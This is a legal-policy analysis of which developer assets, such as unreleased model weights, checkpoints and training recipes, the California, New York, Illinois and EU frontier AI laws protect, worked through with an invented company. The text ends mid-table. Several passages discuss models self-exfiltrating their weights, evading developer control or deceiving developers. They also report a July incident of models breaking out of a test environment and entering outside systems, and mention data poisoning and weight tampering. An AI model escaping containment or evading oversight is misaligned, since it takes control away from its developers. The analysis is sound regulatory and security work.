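# Which assets frontier AI laws require developers to protect

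## Listing what a frontier AI developer could lose

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed. Several laws now impose security duties on these developers, but they name different assets. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 name unreleased model weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The EU's AI Act names the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers have many other valuable assets, some of which are never stored as files.

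### How developers make and run a model

Staff and contractors start by collecting text, code and images as training data. They remove duplicates and harmful material and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes much of its method, describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, mathematical texts, computer code and long documents. Much raw material of this kind is public or for sale, but the filtered selection belongs to the developer alone. For later stages of training, developers also build training environments, which are simulated tasks (such as repairing a faulty program) in which software scores the model's attempts.

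A developer could also lose its training code and the choices written into it. These include the model's architecture (its structure before any learning), the order of the training data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training moves the weights. DeepSeek has published its settings, including the 61 layers of its larger model, but most of its competitors in the United States keep theirs private. A developer's algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, research results and training recipes that make models better or cheaper.

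The code runs on training and serving infrastructure, which consists of chips, data centres, networks and the software that ties them together. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent them. SpaceX leases capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's computing.

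During pre-training, the program shows the model some data, compares the model's prediction with what actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment takes a very large number of arithmetic operations, and the total for a whole run is the usual measure of a model's scale. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a much smaller model, shows how to calculate this total. Each chip performed about 65.5 trillion operations per second in pre-training, and the run took roughly 235,000 chip-hours. Converting the hours to seconds and multiplying the two figures gives 5.5×10^22 operations. Later phases brought the total to 5.7×10^22, so pre-training accounted for nearly all of it.

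Long training runs can go wrong, so developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as they go. When DeepSeek's training became unstable, with sudden jumps in the error, an automatic system returned the run to a slightly earlier state and continued from there. Resuming a run takes more than the weights. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) also lists gradients and optimiser states, which the program uses to work out which way, and how fast, to move each weight, among the assets of the training stage. A checkpoint that includes them lets its holder continue the training.

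Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs further work to become a useful product. In supervised fine-tuning, staff train it on selected examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, people or programs score its outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in this way for mathematics, coding and other fields. It then combined their abilities in a single model by distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. One product can thus have several sets of weights behind it: the base model, the specialists and the final version. Developers may then make derivative models by copying, fine-tuning or further training the models they already have.

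The last stage is the service, in which developers combine the model with other software, including web search tools and classifiers (smaller models that detect and block harmful requests or answers). Outside customers usually use the service through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did, or keep a model for its own staff.

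Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that, in principle, developers protect every stage from data to post-training, along with the classifiers and the architecture. But it identifies the weights after post-training as the most likely immediate target for an attacker.

### Four kinds of harm

The most familiar harm is theft of a copy of the model. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice the theft at first, but it loses exclusive control of the model. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. The thief may be an outside hacker or an employee. Researchers also take seriously the possibility that a model could copy its own weights to an outside machine, and *Expert Survey* (2025),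 a study of research priorities in AI security, includes methods for preventing this.

An attacker can tamper with a model without copying anything out of the developer's systems. They might alter the weights directly, delete a checkpoint, or plant material in the training data so that a model trained months later behaves badly in circumstances they have chosen. Controls on outgoing traffic help against theft but do little against tampering. Limiting who can write to a file helps a great deal. *Threat Modeling for AI* points out that a training process usually needs only to read its datasets, so a developer can withhold permission to change them.

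A third possibility is unauthorised use of a model in place. An intruder who gains access to a developer's systems, or an employee with a private purpose, can run a powerful model on the developer's own chips and take its answers without copying or altering the weights. Distillation by outsiders is hard to classify, because someone who collects a model's answers through an API and trains a rival on them, against the developer's terms, has only used the model in place but ends up with something that approximates a copy.

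A developer can also lose the secrecy of what it knows, including its methods. Unlike a set of weights, a method can exist in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who devised it, all at the same time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, notes that some of the field's most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The study found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect.

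One incident can cause more than one of these harms. For instance, stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to develop them. The distinctions are still useful because a rule aimed at one harm may not address the others. RAND's earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), similarly covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It acknowledges that tampering, outages and the misuse of legitimate APIs also matter, but excludes them.

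### What a thief can do with weights and with methods

Weights attract thieves because whoever has them can use the model without gathering the data, hiring the researchers or repeating the training. According to RAND, a thief would need only two other things. One is enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens for the models of the time. The other is the architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might infer from how the weights are arranged.

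The larger version of the model DeepSeek released in April 2026 has 1.6 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) reports that outside engineers ran this version on launch day, split across eight Nvidia chips, at up to 199 tokens per second. They also trained the smaller version further with reinforcement learning, on 32 chips. The reported speed is for one request at a time, and a service for millions of users would need far more hardware. The engineers also had DeepSeek's cooperation and a published architecture, neither of which a thief could count on. Even so, a group with a modest budget could run a stolen model of this size for its own purposes.

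Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the "immediate, deployable capability" of a weight file with a training recipe, which is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief without these could still sell the recipe to someone who has them. For a well-equipped rival, the recipe may be worth more than any single model, since it can improve every model the rival trains afterwards.

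Figures from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) suggest that a competitor could save a lot of money by stealing a developer's methods. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, over slightly later periods, were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. A competitor that already knew what worked could, in theory, skip much of this, but the evidence that competitors do so is thin. The estimates cover only three companies, and Epoch AI, which published them, notes elsewhere that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, despite all they can learn from the leaders.

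### The example developer

Consider an invented company, the example developer, with revenue of $2 billion. It has the following models.

| Asset | Training operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3×10^26 | Customers use it through an API; the weights stay with the company |
| Model B | 6×10^26 | Only the company's own staff use it |
| Model C | 1.5×10^26 | Anyone can download the weights |
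| Checkpoint D | 7×10^25 so far, of a planned 8×10^26 | Saved copy from an unfinished run |
| Fine-tuned version of A | 10^25 on top of A's | Derivative of Model A |
| Student model S | 4×10^25 | Trained on A's outputs by distillation |

The sizes matter because the state acts apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Model A took about 5,000 times as many operations as EngGPT2. Checkpoint D is a little under 9% of the way through its run, so it is still small by this measure, although the company intends it to become the largest of all. Fine-tuning added only about 3% to the operations already used to train A. Student model S is small counting only its own training, but part of its ability comes from a model more than seven times its size.

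The company trains and serves these models in a data centre it owns and on a cluster of chips it rents from a cloud provider, so the provider controls part of the rented cluster's security. The company also has private training data and private training environments.

Its remaining asset is a training recipe that cuts the computing needed for a given result to a third, so a run of 3×10^26 operations achieves what would otherwise take 9×10^26. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a run by dividing its operations by the number a chip performs in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly price. On Nvidia H800 chips working at a quarter of their peak speed and costing $2 an hour each, 3×10^26 operations take about 340 million chip-hours and cost roughly $670 million. Without the recipe, the same result would cost about $2 billion. A rival that stole the recipe would save about $1.3 billion on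 a single run but would still need $670 million and the equivalent of 38,000 chips working for a year, whereas someone who stole the weights of Model A would need neither.

For each item on this list, we can ask whether a law names it, which of the four harms the law requires developers to protect it against, and for how long. The answers can differ for two assets that look alike, and they can change for a single asset over time. Model B is secret today but may go on sale next year. Model C's weights are already public. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public, but someone who altered the official download could still harm everyone who installed it. The recipe will lose its value when others discover it independently or find something better, which can take weeks to years, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

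## Working out which laws apply and what kind of duty each creates

The example developer has to find out whether a law applies to it before checking which assets the law names. The three state acts have two tests, one for the size of the model and one for the company's revenue. The EU's AI Act has only a test for model size, and its threshold is ten times lower.

### The thresholds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, has a general purpose and can adapt to many tasks. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins would probably fall outside the act, however much computing went into it. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a frontier model or starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold.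 It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporate group can qualify.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tests in nearly the same words. In all three states, the revenue test decides whether a company has any security duties, because only large developers need a frontier AI framework, the document that has to cover the protection of model weights. A company with revenue of $400 million that trained a model with 2×10^26 operations would have to publish a short report when it released the model and notify the state of certain serious incidents. But it could leave the weights unprotected without breaking any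 of the three acts. The main penalties also apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen if the smaller company ignored its reporting duties.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" (the potential for harm on a large scale) if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The duties for models with systemic risk apply regardless of the provider's revenue. They also apply when the weights are published under an open licence, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes.

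The example developer's revenue is $2 billion, so it passes the revenue test easily. Its models compare with the two computing thresholds as follows.

| Asset | Training operations | Above 10^26 (state acts)? | Above 10^25 (EU presumption)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | 6×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Model C | 1.5×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint D | 7×10^25 so far | Not yet | Yes |
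| Fine-tuned version of A | 3.1×10^26 in total | Yes | Yes |
| Student model S | 4×10^25 | No, on its own training alone | Yes |

The fine-tuned version passes the state threshold because the state acts add the computing used for later fine-tuning to that of the original run. Checkpoint D will pass it when the run is one-eighth complete. The unfinished run would make the company a frontier developer even if it had no other models, because the company intends to use well over 10^26 operations. Checkpoint D itself may not yet be a frontier model, because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than that amount.

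Whether a law applies also depends on location. The New York act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and the AI Act is aimed at companies that place models on the EU market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, argues that the three state acts amount to a national standard in practice because developers of advanced models offer their models nationwide. This argument is convincing for Model A, which we can assume has customers in all three states and in Europe. Model B has no customers, so the company could argue that it has never placed the model on the EU market. The New York act would still apply to Model B if staff in New York worked on it or ran it.

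### Dates, penalties and enforcers

| Law | Start of duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California act | January 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York act | 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois act | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
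| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

If someone had stolen the weights of Model B in October 2026, only the California act and the AI Act would have been in force. New York's governor signed the final version of that state's act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed that state's act on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. During 2027, the example developer will have to file a statement of its ownership and contact details in Illinois, but it won't need a framework there yet. This delay makes little practical difference because California and New York will both require a framework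 with almost the same contents by then.

The EU also phased in its rules. For the first year, according to the European Commission, the AI Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them but could not yet use its enforcement powers. These include demanding documents, accessing a model to evaluate it, ordering corrective measures, and imposing fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so a model's launch date can matter as much as its size.

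For the example developer, 3% of turnover is $60 million. A single violation in California could cost it at most $1 million, or 0.05% of turnover, although a court might find several violations in one incident and the act has no rule for counting them. Neither sum is large compared with the roughly $670 million the company spent training Model A. Its commercial reasons to protect the weights are much stronger than the threat of fines.

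New York and Illinois can each charge a large developer a smaller penalty of $1,000 for every day it operates without a current disclosure statement. A new office in the Department of Financial Services is responsible for this in New York, and the state's emergency management agency is responsible in Illinois. Private individuals have little power to enforce the acts. The New York and Illinois acts create no private right to sue over violations. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, although certain safety staff can sue an employer that breaks the act's whistleblower protections.

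### Complying with one's own framework

The state acts address the protection of weights indirectly, by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten matters. Five concern the dangers of the model: how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, reviews them before releasing a model, brings in outside assessors, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Four others concern the use of technical standards, updates to the framework, responses to incidents, and internal governance. The seventh item, the weights clause, covers cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, and is the only one about securing a particular asset.

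So the company writes the detailed rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them. Suppose the example developer's framework requires two senior employees to approve any copying of Model B's weights. If an engineer makes a copy with only one approval, the company has failed to comply, even if the copy never leaves the building. If the company follows the rule but a thief steals the weights through a previously unknown flaw in the storage software, the company may not have broken the law, even though it has lost its most powerful finished model.

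This gives a developer a reason to promise little. A commitment to "appropriate security measures" is much harder to break than a commitment to require two approvals, and the state acts set no minimum standard for the practices themselves. However, a framework that omitted the security of weights altogether would not comply, and failing to publish a compliant framework is itself a violation. A developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it is carrying out its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The New York State Senate text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each matter, whereas the California and Illinois acts require only a description of its approach. A vague framework may therefore be easier to challenge in New York.

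A developer can also change its promises without a regulator's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The example developer could therefore drop the second approval for Model B, explain why, and from then on comply with the weaker rule.

Outsiders may not know exactly what the company has promised. All three acts let it redact published documents to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, and it may well redact the details of how it guards its weights. The company must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the full version for five years. Because of these redactions, employees are an important source of information about violations. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against staff who work on the risk of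 critical safety incidents and report that their employer has broken the act. The amended New York act has no such provision.

An Attorney General may not learn from incident reports about the kind of theft that the weights clause is meant to prevent. In California, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. In New York and Illinois, the deadline is 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred. But unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied Model B and quietly sold it, the developer might not have to report the theft unless the incident met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe.

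### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois goes further than the other two states in checking whether developers keep their promises. A company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the audit's result.

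The auditor checks the company's compliance with the section of the act that contains the framework duty. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for them and enough authority to carry it out. The auditor can also recommend better ways to ensure compliance. Morrison Foerster calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe or whether the practices in the framework would stop a capable thief.

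For Model B, the auditor could ask for the records of who copied the weights and who approved each copy, and compare them with the framework. The act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including the full versions of documents published only in part. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor would have no obvious reason to examine the training recipe unless the framework covered it. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report with sensitive material removed.

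The audit is therefore a weak check unless the framework is detailed. It could even give companies more reason to be vague, since a company that promises less has fewer deviations to explain. But the required assessment of internal controls should make it hard for a company to pass with a well-written document that nobody follows.

### How the state duties could change

New York's new office can make rules to implement the act, and it can consider additional requirements to report or publish information that would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include information gathered after a critical safety incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office. The act does not expressly let the office add to the assets that developers must protect. A rule requiring the example developer to describe how it guards its data centre would probably count as a publication requirement,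 but one ordering it to guard the data centre would be much easier to challenge in court.

If the office required developers to include such a description in their frameworks, developers would arguably have to comply with whatever they wrote, because the act penalises any failure to comply with a framework. But it is unclear whether the office could add this requirement, because the legislature fixed the ten matters itself. The office could more safely suggest changes to the legislature in the annual reports it must produce from 2028.

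California has a similar process for three definitions in its act. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Legislature makes the final decision. Changing these definitions could bring more or fewer companies and models under the weights clause, but the review does not cover the clause itself.

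Federal law could have a larger effect. The California act gives way wherever federal law overrides it. All three states also let a developer follow an approved federal standard in place of some state requirements, though in California and New York this applies only to incident reporting. Illinois treats a developer that meets an approved federal standard as complying with its entire act, "to the extent" that the developer meets that standard. To be approved, the federal standard must have equivalent rules on incident reporting and independent audits, and must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. These conditions do not mention weights. A federal standard with no weights clause could therefore replace the Illinois weights clause, although a court might read "to the extent" to mean that the federal standard replaces only the duties it matches.

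### Adequate protection under the EU's AI Act

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act directly requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The company's own policies do not define this duty. If the example developer followed its two-approval rule but left the servers that hold Model A open to attack, it could comply with its framework in California and still break EU law. The Commission could also accept that the protection was adequate even though an engineer had once broken the company's internal rule.

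The word "adequate" is open to wide interpretation, and the EU Code is meant to help clarify it. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the EU published it in July 2025. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, the Code's Safety and Security chapter calls for protecting models and their physical infrastructure throughout the model's lifecycle to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. The chapter's measures include strict control of user accounts and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password.

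The Code is voluntary. Arab 48 explains that a company that signs it gains a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but that the Code does not replace the Act or exempt anyone from it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Meta refused, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta has the same legal duty as the signatories to protect its models with systemic risk, but it has to show by other means that its protection is adequate. If the Code lists an asset that Article 55 does not mention, a developer that has not signed could reasonably question whether it is obliged to protect that asset.

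The Commission began to use its new powers within weeks. In late August 2026, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In one set of requests, on safety and security, the Commission asked about independent evaluations, the monitoring of models after release, and the protection of models against "physical, human and AI-related risks", according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That wording could cover a break-in at a data centre, a dishonest employee, and a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

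The other set concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received this set alone, but that is probably the total for both sets. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the security questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

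The timing suggests that theft was not the Commission's main concern. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that three of its own models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) presents the requests as a response to these events. Containing a model and protecting it from theft involve some of the same controls, such as limits on network traffic, but a company could do one well and the other badly.

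The requests come before any formal investigation and do not imply that a company has broken the law. Developers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and if the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab 48. None of these accounts mentions questions about algorithmic secrets. The Commission is asking companies to be more open about training data, and wants those that have not yet published a detailed summary of the content they trained on to provide one.

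## Reading the phrase "unreleased model weights"

The weights clause is the same in all three state acts. It covers the cybersecurity practices a developer uses to protect "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by "internal or external parties". The acts don't define "unreleased". On one reading, the example developer must describe how it protects the weights of Model A, its best-selling product, and on another it can leave them out.

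### The wording in the three acts

The acts differ only in how fully a developer must describe the ten matters. The California Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly require a developer to describe its approach, while the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires more detail. For Model B, a sentence about limiting access to staff who need it might be enough in California, but New York could expect the company to explain who grants access and how it tracks copies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the California and New York frameworks "identical", which is true of the ten matters but not of the detail required. The difference does not affect which weights the clause covers.

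All three acts define a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. This excludes some related items. The number of layers in Model B affects its outputs, but staff chose it and training never adjusts it. Optimiser states change throughout training, but the finished model doesn't use them to produce an answer. The classifiers that screen Model A's answers have weights of their own, but they are almost certainly too small and specialised to be frontier models. An intruder who disabled those classifiers by altering their weights would therefore not have altered a "model weight" in the legal sense.

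### Two readings of "unreleased"

On the wide reading, weights are unreleased until the developer publishes them for download, so the clause covers both Model A and Model B, whose weights the company has not published. On the narrow reading, weights are unreleased only until the developer launches the model, so the clause covers Model B but not Model A, which the company has already launched. The clause does not cover Model C on either reading, because anyone can download it.

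The grammar slightly favours the wide reading. "Model weight" is a defined term, so a reader would naturally take "unreleased" to describe the weights. Under the narrow reading, "unreleased" describes only "model", as though the legislatures had written "weights of unreleased models".

The legislatures also had a more precise word for launching a model, "deploy", which all three acts define as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Selling access to Model A is deployment, but letting outside specialists test Model B is not, because the definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The legislatures used "deploy" elsewhere in the same list of ten matters, and Illinois requires a company to keep each audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed" plus five years. If they had wanted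 the protection of weights to end at launch, they could have limited it to models that the developer has not deployed. Courts usually presume that different words in a statute have different meanings.

But courts also presume that a word keeps the same meaning throughout an act, which supports the narrow reading. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the model's "release date". Model A needs such a report, but its weights have never become public, so its release date can only be the day it went on sale. Legislative staff used the word the same way. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill became law, describes a duty to publish a transparency report "for each released model", where the bill refers to deploying one.

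This evidence is good but not conclusive. The date in the transparency report is when the model was released, but the clause is about weights, and a company can release a model as a service without releasing its weights.

The narrow reading also has strange results. If the example developer offered Model B to ten carefully chosen customers, that would be deployment, so the clause would stop covering Model B that day, although nobody outside the company had received the weights. If the company later withdrew Model A from sale and kept the weights in storage, the clause still wouldn't cover them, because the company had once launched the model. If a university received access to Model B mainly to research how it works, this might count as deployment in California and New York but not in Illinois, where the definition also excludes access for research.

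A company could reply that models need special protection before launch, when they may be more capable than anything on sale and may have fewer safeguards. This is a plausible reason for a legislature to single them out, but a thief who can remove a model's safeguards gains much the same power from Model A the day after its launch as the day before. The acts also define catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "storage" of a frontier model, without distinguishing between models on sale and models in development.

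### Earlier uses of the phrase

The phrase is older than the acts. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary commitments that several AI companies made to the US government in July 2023. One was to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies agreed to treat these weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs required it, and run a programme for detecting insider threats. They also agreed to store and work with the weights in a secure environment to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". "Release" here includes leaks, which fits the wide reading.

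The same document contains evidence for the narrow reading. It counts GPT-4 and Claude 2 among "currently released models", although OpenAI and Anthropic had offered them only as services and kept the weights private. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so at first they could cover only models that the companies had not yet launched. The document does not explain whether a model would lose its protection once it was launched.

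Two months later, eight more companies made the commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) says they agreed that weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". This wording is the clearest early example of the wide meaning, because it treats releasing the weights as a separate decision.

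It is uncertain how much a court would rely on this history. The office of California State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said in a Senate press release that SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments by developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But it described those commitments as safety testing and security protocols, and didn't mention weights.

Summaries of the law do little to clarify the phrase. Mayer Brown (2025) reproduces the clause word for word, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* shortens it to a duty to describe how the company "secures unreleased model weights". Morrison Foerster and the Assembly committee restate it without choosing between the readings.

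Developers seem to protect the weights of models they have already launched. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the company's framework covers "how we protect model weights", without limiting this to unreleased ones. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes controls against weight theft as part of the standards under which the company deploys its models. But developers have strong commercial reasons to protect models they sell, whatever the law requires, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic's lawyers read the clause.

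### How the EU Code uses the phrase

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) contains a set of measures for "unreleased model parameters". Its glossary does not define "unreleased" either, but companies that sign the Code must apply its security measures to a model until the parameters are publicly available for download or securely deleted. Launching the model as a service does not end this duty, so the Code's use of the phrase fits only the wide reading.

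The Code appeared less than three months before California's governor signed SB 53. An American court would not have to follow it, but it is good evidence of what the phrase meant to specialists at the time. The Code could also influence what developers write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under the California act and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. A company that uses one document for both has little to gain from a narrow reading in California, because it has to protect the same weights in Europe.

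The wide reading is more likely to be correct. But if a thief stole Model A and California accused the example developer of leaving the model's weights out of its framework, the developer would have a reasonable defence. A cautious developer would include Model A anyway, and would then have to comply with what it had written about the model.

### Modification and transfer

"Modification" covers tampering with the weights. The acts define a single model weight, so changing even a few of Model B's weights would count, for example to make the model insert security flaws into the software it writes for the company. Deletion is less clearly covered. An intruder who erased the only copy of Model B would not have transferred anything, so a court would have to treat the erasure as an extreme form of modification for the law to apply. It is also doubtful that planting harmful material in the training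 data would count, because the company's own authorised training run would then make the changes to the weights.

"Transfer" covers theft. It probably also covers copies that stay inside the company, such as one an engineer makes on an unapproved laptop. The acts use the narrower word "exfiltration" when defining a critical safety incident, which implies that the weights have left the developer's control. The clause does not require bad intent, so it would also cover an employee who uploaded Model B to a public website by mistake.

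The weights clause protects the company's control over its weights but doesn't restrict how the company uses that control. The company decides which changes and transfers to authorise. If its directors approved sending Model B's weights to a business partner with poor security, the clause would not forbid the transfer, though another part of the framework might if the transfer created a catastrophic risk.

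The clause does not mention running a model in place without permission. Suppose an intruder takes over a researcher's account and uses Model B to write malicious software on the company's chips. The intruder neither changes the weights nor moves them off the company's systems. The definition of a critical safety incident lists unauthorised "access to" weights, so the legislatures knew how to include access but left it out of the weights clause.

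An Attorney General could argue that this kind of use does involve a transfer. To run a model, software has to load its weights from storage into the chips' memory. An intruder who started a new copy of Model B on another server would therefore have moved the weights without permission. The argument fits the literal words but wouldn't work if the intruder sent requests to a copy that was already running.

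The framework must also address catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, which could cover some misuse of Model B. But a risk is catastrophic only if the use could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An employee's secret use of Model B to run a profitable business would probably fall outside both items.

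The EU Code deals with access more directly. Its security commitment covers risks from unauthorised access, theft and unauthorised release. Under the Code, companies should protect parameters in storage, in transit and in use. They should also explicitly authorise each person and piece of software that needs access, and check those permissions at least every six months. It is not entirely clear that sending requests to a model counts as access to its parameters, but the intruder in the researcher's account would be a much easier case under the Code than under the state acts.

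### Whether a model can be a "party"

"Internal or external parties" covers anyone who might take or alter the weights, from employees and contractors to hackers and foreign spies. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model that copies its own weights to an outside machine.

The acts do not define "party". New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a company or some other organisation or group, and their definitions do not mention software. The clause uses "party" rather than "person", but elsewhere the acts use "third party" for customers, evaluators and auditors, all of whom are people or organisations.

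The legislatures considered what models might do on their own. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes serious harm from a model "evading the control" of its developer, and a framework must address the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. Because both provisions refer expressly to a frontier model and the weights clause does not, a model is probably not a party under that clause. If an employee told Model B to copy itself to an outside server, the employee would be the party and the model only the tool. It is doubtful whether the clause applies if nobody gave such an instruction.

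For Model B, the item on internal use covers much of this gap, as long as the escape could lead to a catastrophe. That item would not obviously apply if Model A copied itself while working for a customer, though the company would still have to describe how it applies safeguards against catastrophic risks in general. An escape with no prospect of mass harm could fall outside all of these items, even if the company lost control of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

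Many ordinary controls, such as limits on network traffic, work whether or not a model legally counts as a party. That question matters more for precautions aimed specifically at models, because a framework could leave those precautions out of its section on weights.

The EU Code explicitly covers self-exfiltration, in which a model removes its own weights from secure storage. It gives this as an example of an insider threat, which it defines as a hostile operation by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. The definition also includes accidental leaks. Companies that sign the Code should reduce the risk of self-exfiltration by running models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what software can reach.

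### What this means for Models A, B and C

The table shows how the different readings apply to the company's three finished models. The last column assumes that the AI Act applies to all three, which is doubtful for Model B while only the company's own staff use it.

| Model | State acts, wide reading | State acts, narrow reading | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (sold through an API) | Covered | Not covered | Covered, unless a stronger model is downloadable |
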